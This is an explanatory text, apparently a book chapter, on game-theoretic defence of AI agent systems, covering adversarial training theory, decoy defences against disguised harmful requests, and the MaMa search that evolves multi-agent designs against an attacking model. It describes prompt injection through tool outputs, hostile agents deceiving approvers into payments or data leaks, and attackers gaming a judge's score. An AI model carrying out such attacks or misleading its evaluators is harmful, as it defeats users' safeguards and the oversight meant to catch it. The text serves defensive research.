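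Suppose that in the three-design game A2 takes the adversary more effort than A1. The designer thinks the extra effort is equally likely to offset any share of a successful attack's value, from none to all of it. A2 raises the chance of success against D1 by 0.5, so the adversary uses it there only if the extra effort offsets less than half that value, which has probability 0.5. D1 then withstands $(0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65$ of attacks on average. The adversary always prefers the easier A1 against D2 and D3, which withstand 0.3 and 0.45 of attacks, so the designer picks D1.

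If the designer instead believes that the extra cost is never more than half the value of success, the adversary always uses A2 against D1, which then withstands only 0.4 of attacks. D3 was not optimal under any prior on A1 and A2, but it is now the best single design because the probability of each attack depends on the design.

The method can also represent an adversary who is mistaken about the system, for instance one who thinks the planner is D2 when it is D1. The second step is the difficult one, because a designer with no record of past attacks has to guess the adversary's gains and beliefs, and a careful adversary may also be guessing at the designer's forecast. At some point the designer has to stop modeling these guesses and accept a rough estimate.

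### Random failures

*ResMAS* designs multi-agent systems against failures that nobody chose. In each round of discussion, every agent independently gives a random answer with probability $p$. If $F(p)$ is the system's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is the average accuracy over all error rates, divided by the accuracy without errors:

$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)}\int_0^1 F(p)\,dp.$$

The method trains a language model to propose communication links, then rewrites each agent's prompt using examples in which its neighbours corrected or misled it. It had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task, number of agents and number of links. On chess questions with ten agents and 20 links, it scored 0.822, compared with 0.731 for the best rival.

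Because resilience is divided by $F(0)$, a system can score well even if its accuracy is low to begin with. A system that guesses at random has the same accuracy at every error rate, so its resilience is a perfect 1. A designer therefore has to look at accuracy as well, as the *ResMAS* experiments do.

Random failures are also much less harmful than an adversary. Suppose ten agents vote, five of them have failed, and four of the other five have the right answer. If the failed agents answer at random, their votes will usually scatter over the options, so the right answer wins. If they are hostile and agree on a wrong answer, they win by one vote. An adversary would also choose which agents to corrupt, starting with any that the others depend on. In one ten-agent example, *ResMAS* produced a network in which every agent had the same number of links. This leaves no obvious target and might well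 help against an adversary, but the resilience score doesn't measure whether it does.

### Misleading the attacker

A designer can also try to make the adversary's choices worse. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who has one of several harmful aims and picks one of $N$ ways to disguise its request. Combining disguises makes $N$ grow quickly, since ten basic disguises give 45 pairs. The defender divides a budget of effort $c$ among combinations of aim and disguise, and the effort put into a combination is the probability of blocking it. In the basic model, work on one disguise gives no protection against another.

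Let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ be the probabilities of the aims. An attacker who knows the defence uses the least protected disguise for its aim, so effort on an aim helps only if the defender spreads it evenly over all $N$ disguises. The best the defender can do is spend everything on the most common aim, which leaves an attack success rate of

$$1 - \frac{c}{N}\,p_1.$$

Now suppose the defender can make one disguise look like the weak point, for example by appearing to accept such requests while returning harmless, uninformative answers. An attacker who believes this will use that disguise, so the defender needs to guard only one disguise for each aim. When $c$ is a whole number, the success rate falls to

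$$1 - (p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_c).$$

With ten disguises, a budget of 3, and four aims with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the rate falls from 88% to 10%.

The improvement depends on the attacker believing the false signal. An attacker who tries any other disguise meets no defence and always succeeds. If the attacker believes the signal with probability $b$, the success rate in this example is $1 - 0.9b$, so the deception beats the honest defence when $b$ is above about 13%. The threshold is this low only because the honest defence is so weak when protection doesn't carry over between disguises. Wu and colleagues allow some carry-over in a more realistic version of the game, which would raise the threshold. An attacker who checks whether the answers are useful is also likely to stop believing the signal after a few attempts.

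Wu and colleagues, who call the defence provably optimal, prove that it is the best way to spend the budget on an attacker who is already misled. It is not an equilibrium between players who know each other's strategies, because an attacker who knew about the deception would gain by switching disguises. The defence substantially reduced the success of their own attack on every model they tested, but that attack looks for apparent weak points and then concentrates on them, so it is especially easy to mislead this way.

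Deception can work even against an attacker who knows the defender's method, as long as the outcome of the random draw stays hidden. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies honeypots, decoy resources that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. The defender places a few of them at random along the routes through a network, and the attacker picks a route knowing the odds but not the locations. The game is zero-sum, and the defender can compute exactly the maximin odds, which give it the best guaranteed expected payoff even if the attacker knows them.

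The defender has to recompute those odds whenever the network changes, which becomes slow on large networks, so Sayed and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the new odds. They used 1,524 changes absent from the training data. Fine-tuning lowered exploitability for all six open-weight models. Without fine-tuning, no model, including four proprietary ones, did as well as spreading the honeypots evenly. A designer who asks an off-the-shelf model how to randomise a defence may therefore do worse than one who gives every option the same probability.

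## Minimax optimisation and adversarial training

The honeypot game is small enough for a computer to solve exactly, but a game involving a neural network is usually too large, because the network has millions of adjustable weights and an adversary can alter its input in too many ways to list. The usual approximation is adversarial training, which repeatedly trains the model on inputs that currently make it fail. Researchers worked out most of the theory on image classifiers, where every image has a known correct label and a change to a pixel is easy to measure.

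### The worst change to each input

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ is high when the model considers the correct label unlikely. The adversary may add to the image any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$, which in their main experiments limits how far each pixel value can move. Training should then solve

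$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

A loss is a payoff with its sign reversed, so here the designer minimises the loss and the adversary maximises it. The inner maximisation over $\delta$ is the problem of attacking a fixed model, and the outer minimisation over $\theta$ is the problem of training a model that withstands those attacks.

The adversary chooses how to change each image, but the images come from ordinary data and the formula averages over them. An adversary who can also choose the image can do more damage than this average shows.

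In practice, training takes a small batch of images, searches for a damaging change to each, and moves the weights one small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the changed images. This ignores the fact that the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which ignoring it is harmless. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss on one image and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta,\delta)$ its worst case. Suppose that $S$ is compact and that $g$ has a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$. If exactly one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

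$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The designer can find the worst change, $\delta^*$, treat it as fixed and compute the gradient as usual. This works because, when the weights move slightly, $\delta^*$ remains almost as damaging as the new worst change, so the loss under $\delta^*$ and the worst-case loss vary at the same rate.

The rule can fail if several changes tie for worst. Suppose a guard chooses a position $x$ in a corridor of length 1, an intruder chooses a position $y$, and the guard's loss is $(x-y)^2$. The guard's best position is the middle, where an intruder at either end causes the same loss. A gradient step computed for an intruder at $y=1$ moves the guard from the middle towards 1, which raises the worst-case loss because the intruder can choose 0 instead.

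Mądry and colleagues claim that a step against the gradient, computed at any worst change, lowers the worst-case loss. They prove only that a step along the gradient raises it. In the middle of the corridor, a step in either direction raises the worst-case loss, so the claim fails there. Ties between equally bad changes are common in good designs, because a designer who keeps strengthening the weakest point soon has several equally weak points. Training then has to account for all of them at once.

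Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's other conditions also fail for neural networks, because the loss is not differentiable everywhere and the search finds only approximate maxima. They relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

### When the search for attacks is weak

A search that misses the worst change underestimates the worst-case loss. Training against such a search can lower the measured loss by making the model withstand more attacks or by making the search fail.

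Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against a search that takes a single gradient step. The network correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images and 95.1% of images altered by that search, but none of the images altered by a seven-step search with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

The 95.1% accuracy under attack was a warning sign, because an attack should not make images easier to classify. The one-step search produced such a narrow range of changes that the network had overfitted to them. If an agent system does better under attack than in ordinary use, its designer should suspect that the attack is a poor test.

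A network trained against the seven-step search correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step search. On handwritten digits, a network trained the same way scored 93.2% against a single 40-step search and 89.3% against a 100-step search run from 20 random starting points.

Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images to see whether much longer searches would find changes with a higher loss. The final losses were close together, so the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they did not rule out isolated changes with a much higher loss.

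Training against a strong search can also fail when the model is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the longer search, the networks ended up giving every image the same label. A travel planner that refuses every request fails in a similar way.

### Gradient steps that go round in circles

Even with a perfect search for attacks, the two players may never settle if both adjust their choices by gradient steps. Take $f(x,y) = xy$, where the designer chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the adversary chooses $y$ to make it large. At the solution, $x = y = 0$, neither gains by moving alone. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new positions are

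$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2),$$

so every step takes the pair further from the solution. With $\eta = 0.1$ the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, and after 100 steps it is about 1.64 times as large. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. If the players take turns instead, the pair circles the solution without approaching it, although the average of its positions does approach it.

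Better methods converge in this game. In the extragradient method, the players first work out where the ordinary step would take them, then move from their original positions using the gradients at that point. With the same step size, the distance shrinks to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps. Methods of this kind work for smooth functions that are convex-concave, meaning bowl-shaped in the designer's variables and dome-shaped in the adversary's, but a neural network's loss generally doesn't have this shape.

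### What a local solution is, and how hard it is to find

Without that shape, a game may have no equilibrium in single choices. In the corridor, the guard wants to be near the intruder and the intruder wants to be far away, so wherever they stand, one of them will move. But if the guard commits first, the game still has a solution, in which the guard stands in the middle and the intruder goes to one end.

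Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that adversarial training has this order, since the adversary attacks a classifier that the designer has already chosen. They define a local version of the solution. At a local minimax point $(x^*,y^*)$, the adversary cannot gain by a small move, and the designer cannot gain by a small move once the adversary has made a small adjustment in reply. Formally, there must be a number $\delta_0 > 0$ and a function $h$, with $h(\delta) \to 0$ as $\delta \to 0$, such that for every positive $\delta \le \delta_0$ and all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$,

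$$f(x^*,y)\ \le\ f(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ \max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le h(\delta)} f(x,y').$$

For $f(x,y) = -x^2+5xy-y^2$, the point $(0,0)$ is local minimax but not a local Nash equilibrium. The designer gains by moving if the adversary stays at 0, because $f$ becomes $-x^2$, but loses if the adversary replies with $y = x$, because $f$ becomes $3x^2$. Jin and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting and apart from some degenerate cases, the points where alternating gradient training can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points.

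The definition of a local minimax point allows only nearby replies. In the corridor, a guard who steps from the middle towards an intruder at $y=1$ gains against every nearby reply and loses only if the intruder runs to the other end. The true solution, with the guard in the middle, is therefore not a local minimax point, and this game has none. An adversary who switches from poisoned web pages to a hostile agent is also making a distant reply, so a design on which training has settled may be secure only against small variations of the current attack.

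Even local solutions can be hard to find. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) studied approximate local equilibria, at which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a short distance. They proved that for smooth functions such a point always exists if the distance is short enough, but that finding one is PPAD-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game.

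Daskalakis and colleagues also considered algorithms that can only query the value and gradient of $f$ at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of queries they need grows exponentially in the dimension or in another measure of difficulty, such as $1/\varepsilon$. For ordinary minimisation, the number grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, because each gradient step lowers the same quantity, which can't fall forever. In a minimax problem, the two players have opposite aims, so there is no shared quantity that every step improves.

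The 2020 proofs needed constraints that tied the two players' choices together, but in most games each player chooses freely from its own set. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard when the players' choices are not tied together. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then proved that the exponential lower bound also holds in this case.

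Minimax optimisation can be hard even for simple functions. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved this in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* for sums of terms that each multiply at most two variables, with every variable in at most three terms. The problem is easy for a single term $xy$, but it can be hard for a sum of such terms if some of them multiply two variables of the same player.

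These theorems concern the hardest functions in each class, and the loss of a particular network may be much easier to optimise. But they mean that no fast method can guarantee reaching even a local solution for every function in such a class, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

### Retraining against the latest attack

Training can fail to reach a robust equilibrium even when that equilibrium is easy to describe. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of a weighted sum of features.

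Suppose a feature averages +0.01 in the first class and −0.01 in the second, and the adversary can shift it by up to 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts the first class down to −0.01 and the second up to +0.01. A classifier retrained on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the classes the other way, to +0.03 and −0.03, so the next classifier gives the feature a positive weight again and the cycle repeats.

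At the equilibrium, the adversary shifts each class by just 0.01, so that both average zero. The feature is then useless and the classifier ignores it. Balcan and colleagues proved that only one classifier is possible at equilibrium, and that it gives no weight to any feature whose average the adversary can cancel. The adversary doesn't need its full budget. Every shift does equally well against a classifier that ignores the feature, and the classifier would not improve by using the feature again when the shift is 0.01.

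The test used artificial data with about 2,000 such weak features and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time and that the adversary could not reverse. Alternating retraining produced a classifier that was right on every unaltered example and wrong on every attacked one. The comparison method put the formula for the worst shift directly into the loss, so the attack changed along with the weights during optimisation. The resulting classifier was right 70% of the time, with or without an attack.

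The proof assumes that each side computes a full best response in every round. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, the two methods were about equally robust when the classifier took one gradient step per round. With a second step, the robust accuracy of alternate retraining dropped by 10%, and with a third by almost 20%. This fits Danskin's theorem, which justifies a small step from the current weights but not complete retraining against a fixed attack. A team that rebuilds its travel planner after each incident is closer to complete retraining.

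The result covers only linear classifiers with independent features. According to *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), earlier theoretical work had analysed the equilibrium of adversarial training only in toy models.

### A loss that misleads the attacker

The standard formula gives both players the same loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake even when the players' real aims are exactly opposed. Both players care about the number of wrong labels, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

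Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never lower than the error. A defender who pushes it down therefore pushes down the errors beneath it. But an attacker who pushes it up may raise it without causing a single error. Here is a version of their example with ten labels:

| Change to the image | Probability of correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Cross-entropy | Model errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
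| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, which makes the model very unsure but leaves its answer correct. Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximise the margin instead, which is the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the correct one. If we use the probabilities as scores, the margin is −0.01 for A and +0.02 for B, so the attacker picks B. With $f_\theta(x)_j$ as the model's score for label $j$, and $\ell$ as the cross-entropy, the training problem becomes

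$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big], \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\ \max_{j\neq y}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

The game is no longer zero-sum, although the players' real aims haven't changed. Paulus and colleagues, by contrast, question whether the aims are opposed in the first place.

Robey and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, where standard adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, meaning that accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then falls. Against a ten-step gradient search, the standard model's accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% at the end of training, while the accuracy of a model trained with separate objectives fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. A designer who saves the standard model at its peak would therefore gain little or no robustness by switching to separate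 objectives.

Robust overfitting has been attributed to the shared loss, but the experiment behind that claim doesn't establish the cause. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* instead attributes it to the model memorising features that stop being predictive under attack, after the learning rate drops.

The new objective also worked well for testing. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that uses more steps and restarts. However, an existing attack aimed at chosen wrong labels did at least as well on all nine. Under AutoAttack, the models classified between 63.3% and 70.7% of images correctly, well above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 against a simpler attack with the same limit on pixel changes.

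### Keeping the old designs and attacks

Alternating best responses can cycle because each player answers only the opponent's latest move. H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum proposed a remedy in 2003, the double oracle method, in which both players keep their earlier moves. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a short list of designs and a short list of attacks, and measure the payoff of every pair.
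2. Solve this small game for each player's best mixed strategy.
3. Search all possible designs for the best response to the adversary's mixture, and all possible attacks for the best response to the designer's.
4. Add both to the lists and repeat until neither search finds an improvement.

In the three-design game, where payoffs are the chance of withstanding the attack, the method takes three rounds if it starts with D1 and A1:

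| Round | Designs | Attacks | Solution of the small game | Designer's mixture guarantees | Best design against the adversary's mixture gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | A1 | D1 against A1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | D1 | A1, A2 | D1 against A2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | D1, D2 | A1, A2 | Equal mixture against 40–60 mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The value of the full game lies between the last two columns, so a designer who stops early knows how much is still uncertain. When the two columns are equal, the small game's solution also solves the full game. If the numbers of designs and attacks are finite, the payoffs are exact and both searches are perfect, the columns eventually become equal, because every round before that adds at least one new design or attack. In the worst case, the lists grow to include every design and attack.

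If the search for attacks can fall short of the best attack's payoff by up to $e$, the final mixture guarantees the reported value minus $e$, but $e$ is unknown for text attacks.

The method never finds D3, the best single design, because D3 isn't a best response to any mixture of attacks. A designer who can't hide which design is in use has to find D3 by comparing each design's worst case directly.

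In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended the double oracle method to games in which nobody can compute a best response. Their method, policy-space response oracles, uses reinforcement learning to train a new model against the opponent's current mixture, and estimates the payoffs by playing the models against each other. The designer can choose how to weight the old opponents, but putting all the weight on the newest one reduces the method to alternating best responses, with their cycles.

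### From pixels to agent systems

Researchers extended adversarial training from images to systems that act. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017. In this method, one model learns to control a simulated robot while a second learns to push it off balance. The two models take turns training and have opposite rewards. The resulting controllers performed better under changes in mass and friction than controllers trained without an adversary.

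*Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) applies the minimax formula to agents in a shared environment. Its adversary applies a numerical shock to what an agent observes, such as a sudden rise in demand from other agents, rather than writing text. If an agent's actions depend too sharply on its observations, the search for the worst shock can oscillate. The usual fix limits the agent's sensitivity to every change in its observations, which also makes it less responsive to ordinary events.

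Mumcu and Yilmaz limit a policy's sensitivity only in the directions that the search for the worst shock follows. They prove that this allows every policy that the usual limit allows, so the best achievable ordinary performance is at least as good. They also prove that the search climbs without oscillating if its steps are small enough. But a stable search may still miss the worst shock, and an adversary who searches differently may find directions that the limit doesn't cover.

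The travel planner is further from the original setting, because almost every term in the formula changes.

| | Image classifier | Agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's move | Small change to each pixel | Text on a web page or in an agent's instructions |
| Result of one trial | Loss and its gradient | A score that varies between runs |
| Designer's move | Weights | Roles, tools, permissions and links, sometimes weights |
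| Test of failure | Known correct label | Judge's rating of messages and actions |

A photograph of a dog still looks like a dog after every pixel value changes by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so its label stays correct. Text has no similarly simple measure of distance that preserves meaning, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Paulus and colleagues use a judge model to reject rewritten requests that change the original meaning, so which attacks are allowed depends partly on that model's decisions.

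Each trial also gives the search less information. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and one gradient computation shows how the loss responds to all of them. Estimating that gradient from scores alone takes at least one extra run per value. The designer of an agent system that calls outside tools and models usually has only scores.

A designer who changes a permission or a link can't take the small steps that Danskin's theorem requires, because a permission is either granted or not. Double oracle methods suit such choices better because they need no gradients, but they need many measurements. With 20 designs, 30 attacks and 25 runs per pair, measuring every pair takes 15,000 runs, and each additional design takes another 750.

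The judge's score plays the same role as cross-entropy does for a classifier, and it can mislead an attacker in the same way. Suppose one attack makes the planner write an alarming message but take no action, and the judge rates the run 1 out of 5 for safety. Another attack makes the planner quietly pay a stranger, and the judge rates that run 3. An attacker trained to lower the score will learn to produce alarming messages, and the designer will never see the payment. Rewarding the attacker only when money leaves the account would avoid this, but the search would be slower because the attacker would get no credit for getting close.

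## Searching over system designs with an attacking model

A designer can't use gradients to choose permissions or communication links, but a language model can read a design, see how an attack got past it and propose a change. MaMa, a search method that Nöther and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, works this way. One model proposes agent systems, a second attacks each of them, and the most harmful attacks guide later proposals.

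### Designs written by a language model

Automated design of agent systems predates MaMa. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024), a model writes new agent systems as Python code. It reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, programs it and reviews the result twice to check that it is new. ADAS then tests the design on sample tasks and adds it to the archive.

As the archive grows, the model has more to read. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that showing the model every earlier design gave worse results than showing it none. The same study found that automated design rarely recovers its cost. *AFlow* (2024) arranges the designs in a tree instead. Each node is a complete system, and the search picks one to modify, using a record of which earlier changes to it helped. It can also return to a blank template, which helps when small changes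 no longer improve the current designs.

ADAS and AFlow optimise task performance. Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder also selects for safety. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports that selecting for capability and safety together worked better than selecting for either alone, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that AgentBreeder's search improved safety by 79.4%. MaMa adds an opponent that looks for new attacks on every design.

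### One generation of the search

MaMa starts from a simple system that already limits each agent's tools and filters their use. It then runs for 25 generations, each with the same steps:

1. The program draws one design from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores.
2. The designing model, GPT-5.1, reads this design, a judge's comments on its work and the five most harmful attacks found against it. It then makes one change, such as rewriting an agent's instructions, adding or removing an agent, changing the rule for who speaks next, or adding a few tools.
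3. The new design runs ten times without an attack, and a judge model rates its quality.
4. The attacking model, Qwen3 32B, tries 25 attacks one after another. Each attack rewrites the instructions of one agent and runs once. Before writing a new attack, the model sees the five most harmful ones so far.
5. The design, its scores and the five most harmful attacks go into the archive.

MaMa finally returns the design with the highest equally weighted sum of quality without an attack and safety under attack. The agents inside the designs all run on Llama 3.3 70B. Nöther and colleagues chose a different company's model as the attacker because of refusals. They don't name the model they used for the judges.

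Let $r_i$ be the total score of design $i$, $r_{\max}$ the highest total in the archive and $n$ the number of designs in it. The first step draws design $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\gamma(r_i-r_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\gamma(r_j-r_{\max})}}.$$

With probability $\lambda = 0.3$, the program picks a design uniformly at random. Otherwise it uses the probabilities given by the second fraction, which has the same form as quantal response. The parameter $\gamma = 3$ sets how strongly the scores affect these probabilities. Subtracting $r_{\max}$ keeps the exponentials from becoming too large without changing the probabilities.

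If the archive contains three designs with totals of 8, 7.5 and 7, their probabilities of being drawn are 65%, 22% and 13%. Without the equal-chance part, the weakest would have only 4%. Weaker designs are worth drawing because a single change may make one of them better than the current best. The rule comes from AFlow. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) uses it too, but draws only from the starting design and the three best.

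Each generation takes 35 runs, so a full search takes 875 runs per environment. Each run is limited to 50 messages and tool calls. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) found that when models managed the whole design process themselves, the weaker ones often settled on a minimal design early and stopped improving it. The search avoids this problem because its number of generations is fixed.

### The designs it found

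Nöther and colleagues tested MaMa in the four simulated environments of their own benchmark, BAD-ACTS. One is the travel planner. The others are a personal assistant with access to notes, a calendar and a bank account, a team that writes and illustrates financial articles, and a team that writes and tests code. The safety scores below run from 1 to 5, and each is the mean of the five lowest-scoring runs out of 25.

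| Environment | Starting system, no attack | Starting system, attacked | MaMa's design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Article writing | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

These are large improvements. On the travel planner's scale, a 2 is a potentially serious problem, a 3 is a minor harm such as buying an unrelated ticket, and a 4 is a harmless annoyance. The starting planner did something seriously harmful in most of its five worst runs, while the new one mostly did something annoying. But a mean can hide a bad run, since a 3.8 could come from four 4s and one 3 or from two 5s, two 4s and a 1.

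The designing model mostly added agents that check other agents. The planner's starting system let the planning agent send unfiltered instructions to the agents that act on them. The designing model put a safety agent between them. The attacking model then had to target the acting agents directly, which was less effective.

Many of the designs require at least three agents for each action. One agent requests it, a second prepares it, for instance by drafting the message, and a third approves it, so a single hostile agent has to deceive two others. Agents also watch each other and try to repair any damage. In one case, they sent apologies after a hostile agent had sent spam. Such repairs help much less when the hostile agent has transferred money or leaked a passport number.

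The safer designs had about the same quality as before in travel planning and higher quality in the other three environments, partly because the designing model also added agents such as one that keeps a checklist of finished tasks. In some cases, MaMa's design scored higher for quality than a design from the same search without the attacker, which optimised only quality. This couldn't happen if the search were exact, because optimising only quality would then find the design with the highest quality. The result suggests that noise in the scores, or luck in the search, can affect quality scores more than optimising for safety does.

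The designer can also change the balance between quality and safety after the search. The archive keeps every design with both scores, so the designer can choose a more cautious one without searching again. However, a search that weighted the two scores equally may not have explored the most cautious designs.

### Other attacks

A design might withstand only the kind of attack that shaped it, so Nöther and colleagues tried two others. In the targeted attack, the attacking model had to make a particular agent perform a specified harmful action, and a fixed rule checked whether the agent had done so. In the tool injection attack, the adversary controlled no agent but could place instructions in a tool's output.

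They compared MaMa's designs with the starting system's tool limits and filters, with "delimiters", which mark outside text and tell the agents to treat it as data, and with guardian agents, which intercept messages and tool calls and stop the run if they see something malicious. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Attack and environment | Tool limits and filters | Delimiters added | Guardian agents | MaMa |
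|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, travel planning | 56.5% | not tested | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Targeted, personal assistant | 39.5% | not tested | 30.6% | 15.0% |
| Targeted, article writing | 9.0% | not tested | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Targeted, code generation | 46.7% | not tested | 44.8% | 24.8% |
| Tool injection, travel planning | 21.1% | 19.0% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Tool injection, personal assistant | 46.3% | 46.3% | 29.9% | 24.5% |
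| Tool injection, article writing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool injection, code generation | 10.3% | 7.9% | 9.4% | 9.7% |

The travel planner did best, with tool injection almost eliminated. The personal assistant still followed about a quarter of the injected instructions, which is far too many for a system with access to a bank account. The article writers call their tools only at the end of a run, when an injection comes too late to matter, so their zeros don't measure the defences.

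In code generation, MaMa did slightly worse against tool injection than delimiters and guardian agents, though the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated tests. A mistake in the designing model's instructions may have contributed. As published, its task description for code generation defines safety in terms of sent messages and booked activities, text that seems to come from the travel planner. The effect may have been small, because the judge had the right criteria for code and the designing model could still learn from the attacks.

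The designs also held up when Gemma 3 27B attacked them, when GPT-5-mini ran the agents, and when both changes were made. All the worst-run safety scores stayed between 3.7 and 4.8. Nöther and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of the defences, but their figures support this only weakly. Replacing Llama with GPT-5-mini raised the score in four of eight comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in two.

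### More hostile agents, and the cost of a search

MaMa designed these systems to withstand one hostile agent. Most stayed about as safe when the adversary controlled two or three agents as when it controlled one, but safety fell steeply beyond three. This is surprising for designs in which three agents can complete an action together, since an adversary who controls the right three needs no other agent's approval. The tools or other agents may have stopped the harm, or the attacking model may have been bad at choosing three agents and coordinating them, in which case the test overstates how safe the designs are.

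Designing against more hostile agents from the start generally lowered quality, most clearly in the personal assistant designed against three, and didn't steadily improve safety. On this evidence, it is better to design against one hostile agent and then test against several.

The search is slow, but a small team could run it. On a machine with two Nvidia H200 GPUs, 25 generations took just over two days for the travel planner, about two and a half for article writing, and more than four and a half each for the personal assistant and code generation. Calls to OpenAI's models cost \$72.15 in total for all the experiments, not counting the hardware. For comparison, *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports about \$44 for one AFlow search with the recommended settings and no attacker.

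A designer would also have to repeat at least part of the search whenever the tools or the models change. Nöther and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the scores of new designs. This would reduce the number of runs, but the predictions could be wrong.

### How far the search solves the game

Nöther and colleagues presented MaMa as a method "for approximately solving this game" in the first version of their paper, but call it "inspired by this formalization" in the ICML version. The later wording fits better because they have no bound on how far the resulting design is from the best one, or how far the attacks are from a best response.

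The weakest part is the search for attacks. The measured worst case depends heavily on which model does the attacking. When Nöther and colleagues compared candidates on the travel planner, the five most harmful attacks averaged as follows:

| Attacking model | Safety of the planner |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.9 |
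| Mistral 7B | 4.84 |

A designer who had used Mistral as the attacker would have concluded that the planner was almost perfectly safe. Nothing suggests that Gemma is the strongest possible attacker, so a more capable model that will carry out attacks would probably expose worse failures.

Twenty-five attempts are also too few to find rare attacks reliably. If one in a hundred of the attacks the model might write is devastating, 25 independent attempts will miss it 78% of the time. Because each attack runs only once, an attack that works half the time will look harmless half the time. The attacking model's instructions also list the kinds of harm to aim for in each environment, so it is less likely to try a harm that isn't listed.

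MaMa keeps old designs but restarts its search for attacks with each new design. An attack that defeated an early design may therefore never be tested against a later one, whereas the double oracle method keeps every old attack. By the end, the archive holds about 125 of the most harmful attacks. Running them all against the two or three best designs would take far fewer runs than the search, though some attacks would first need rewriting because the agents they target have changed.

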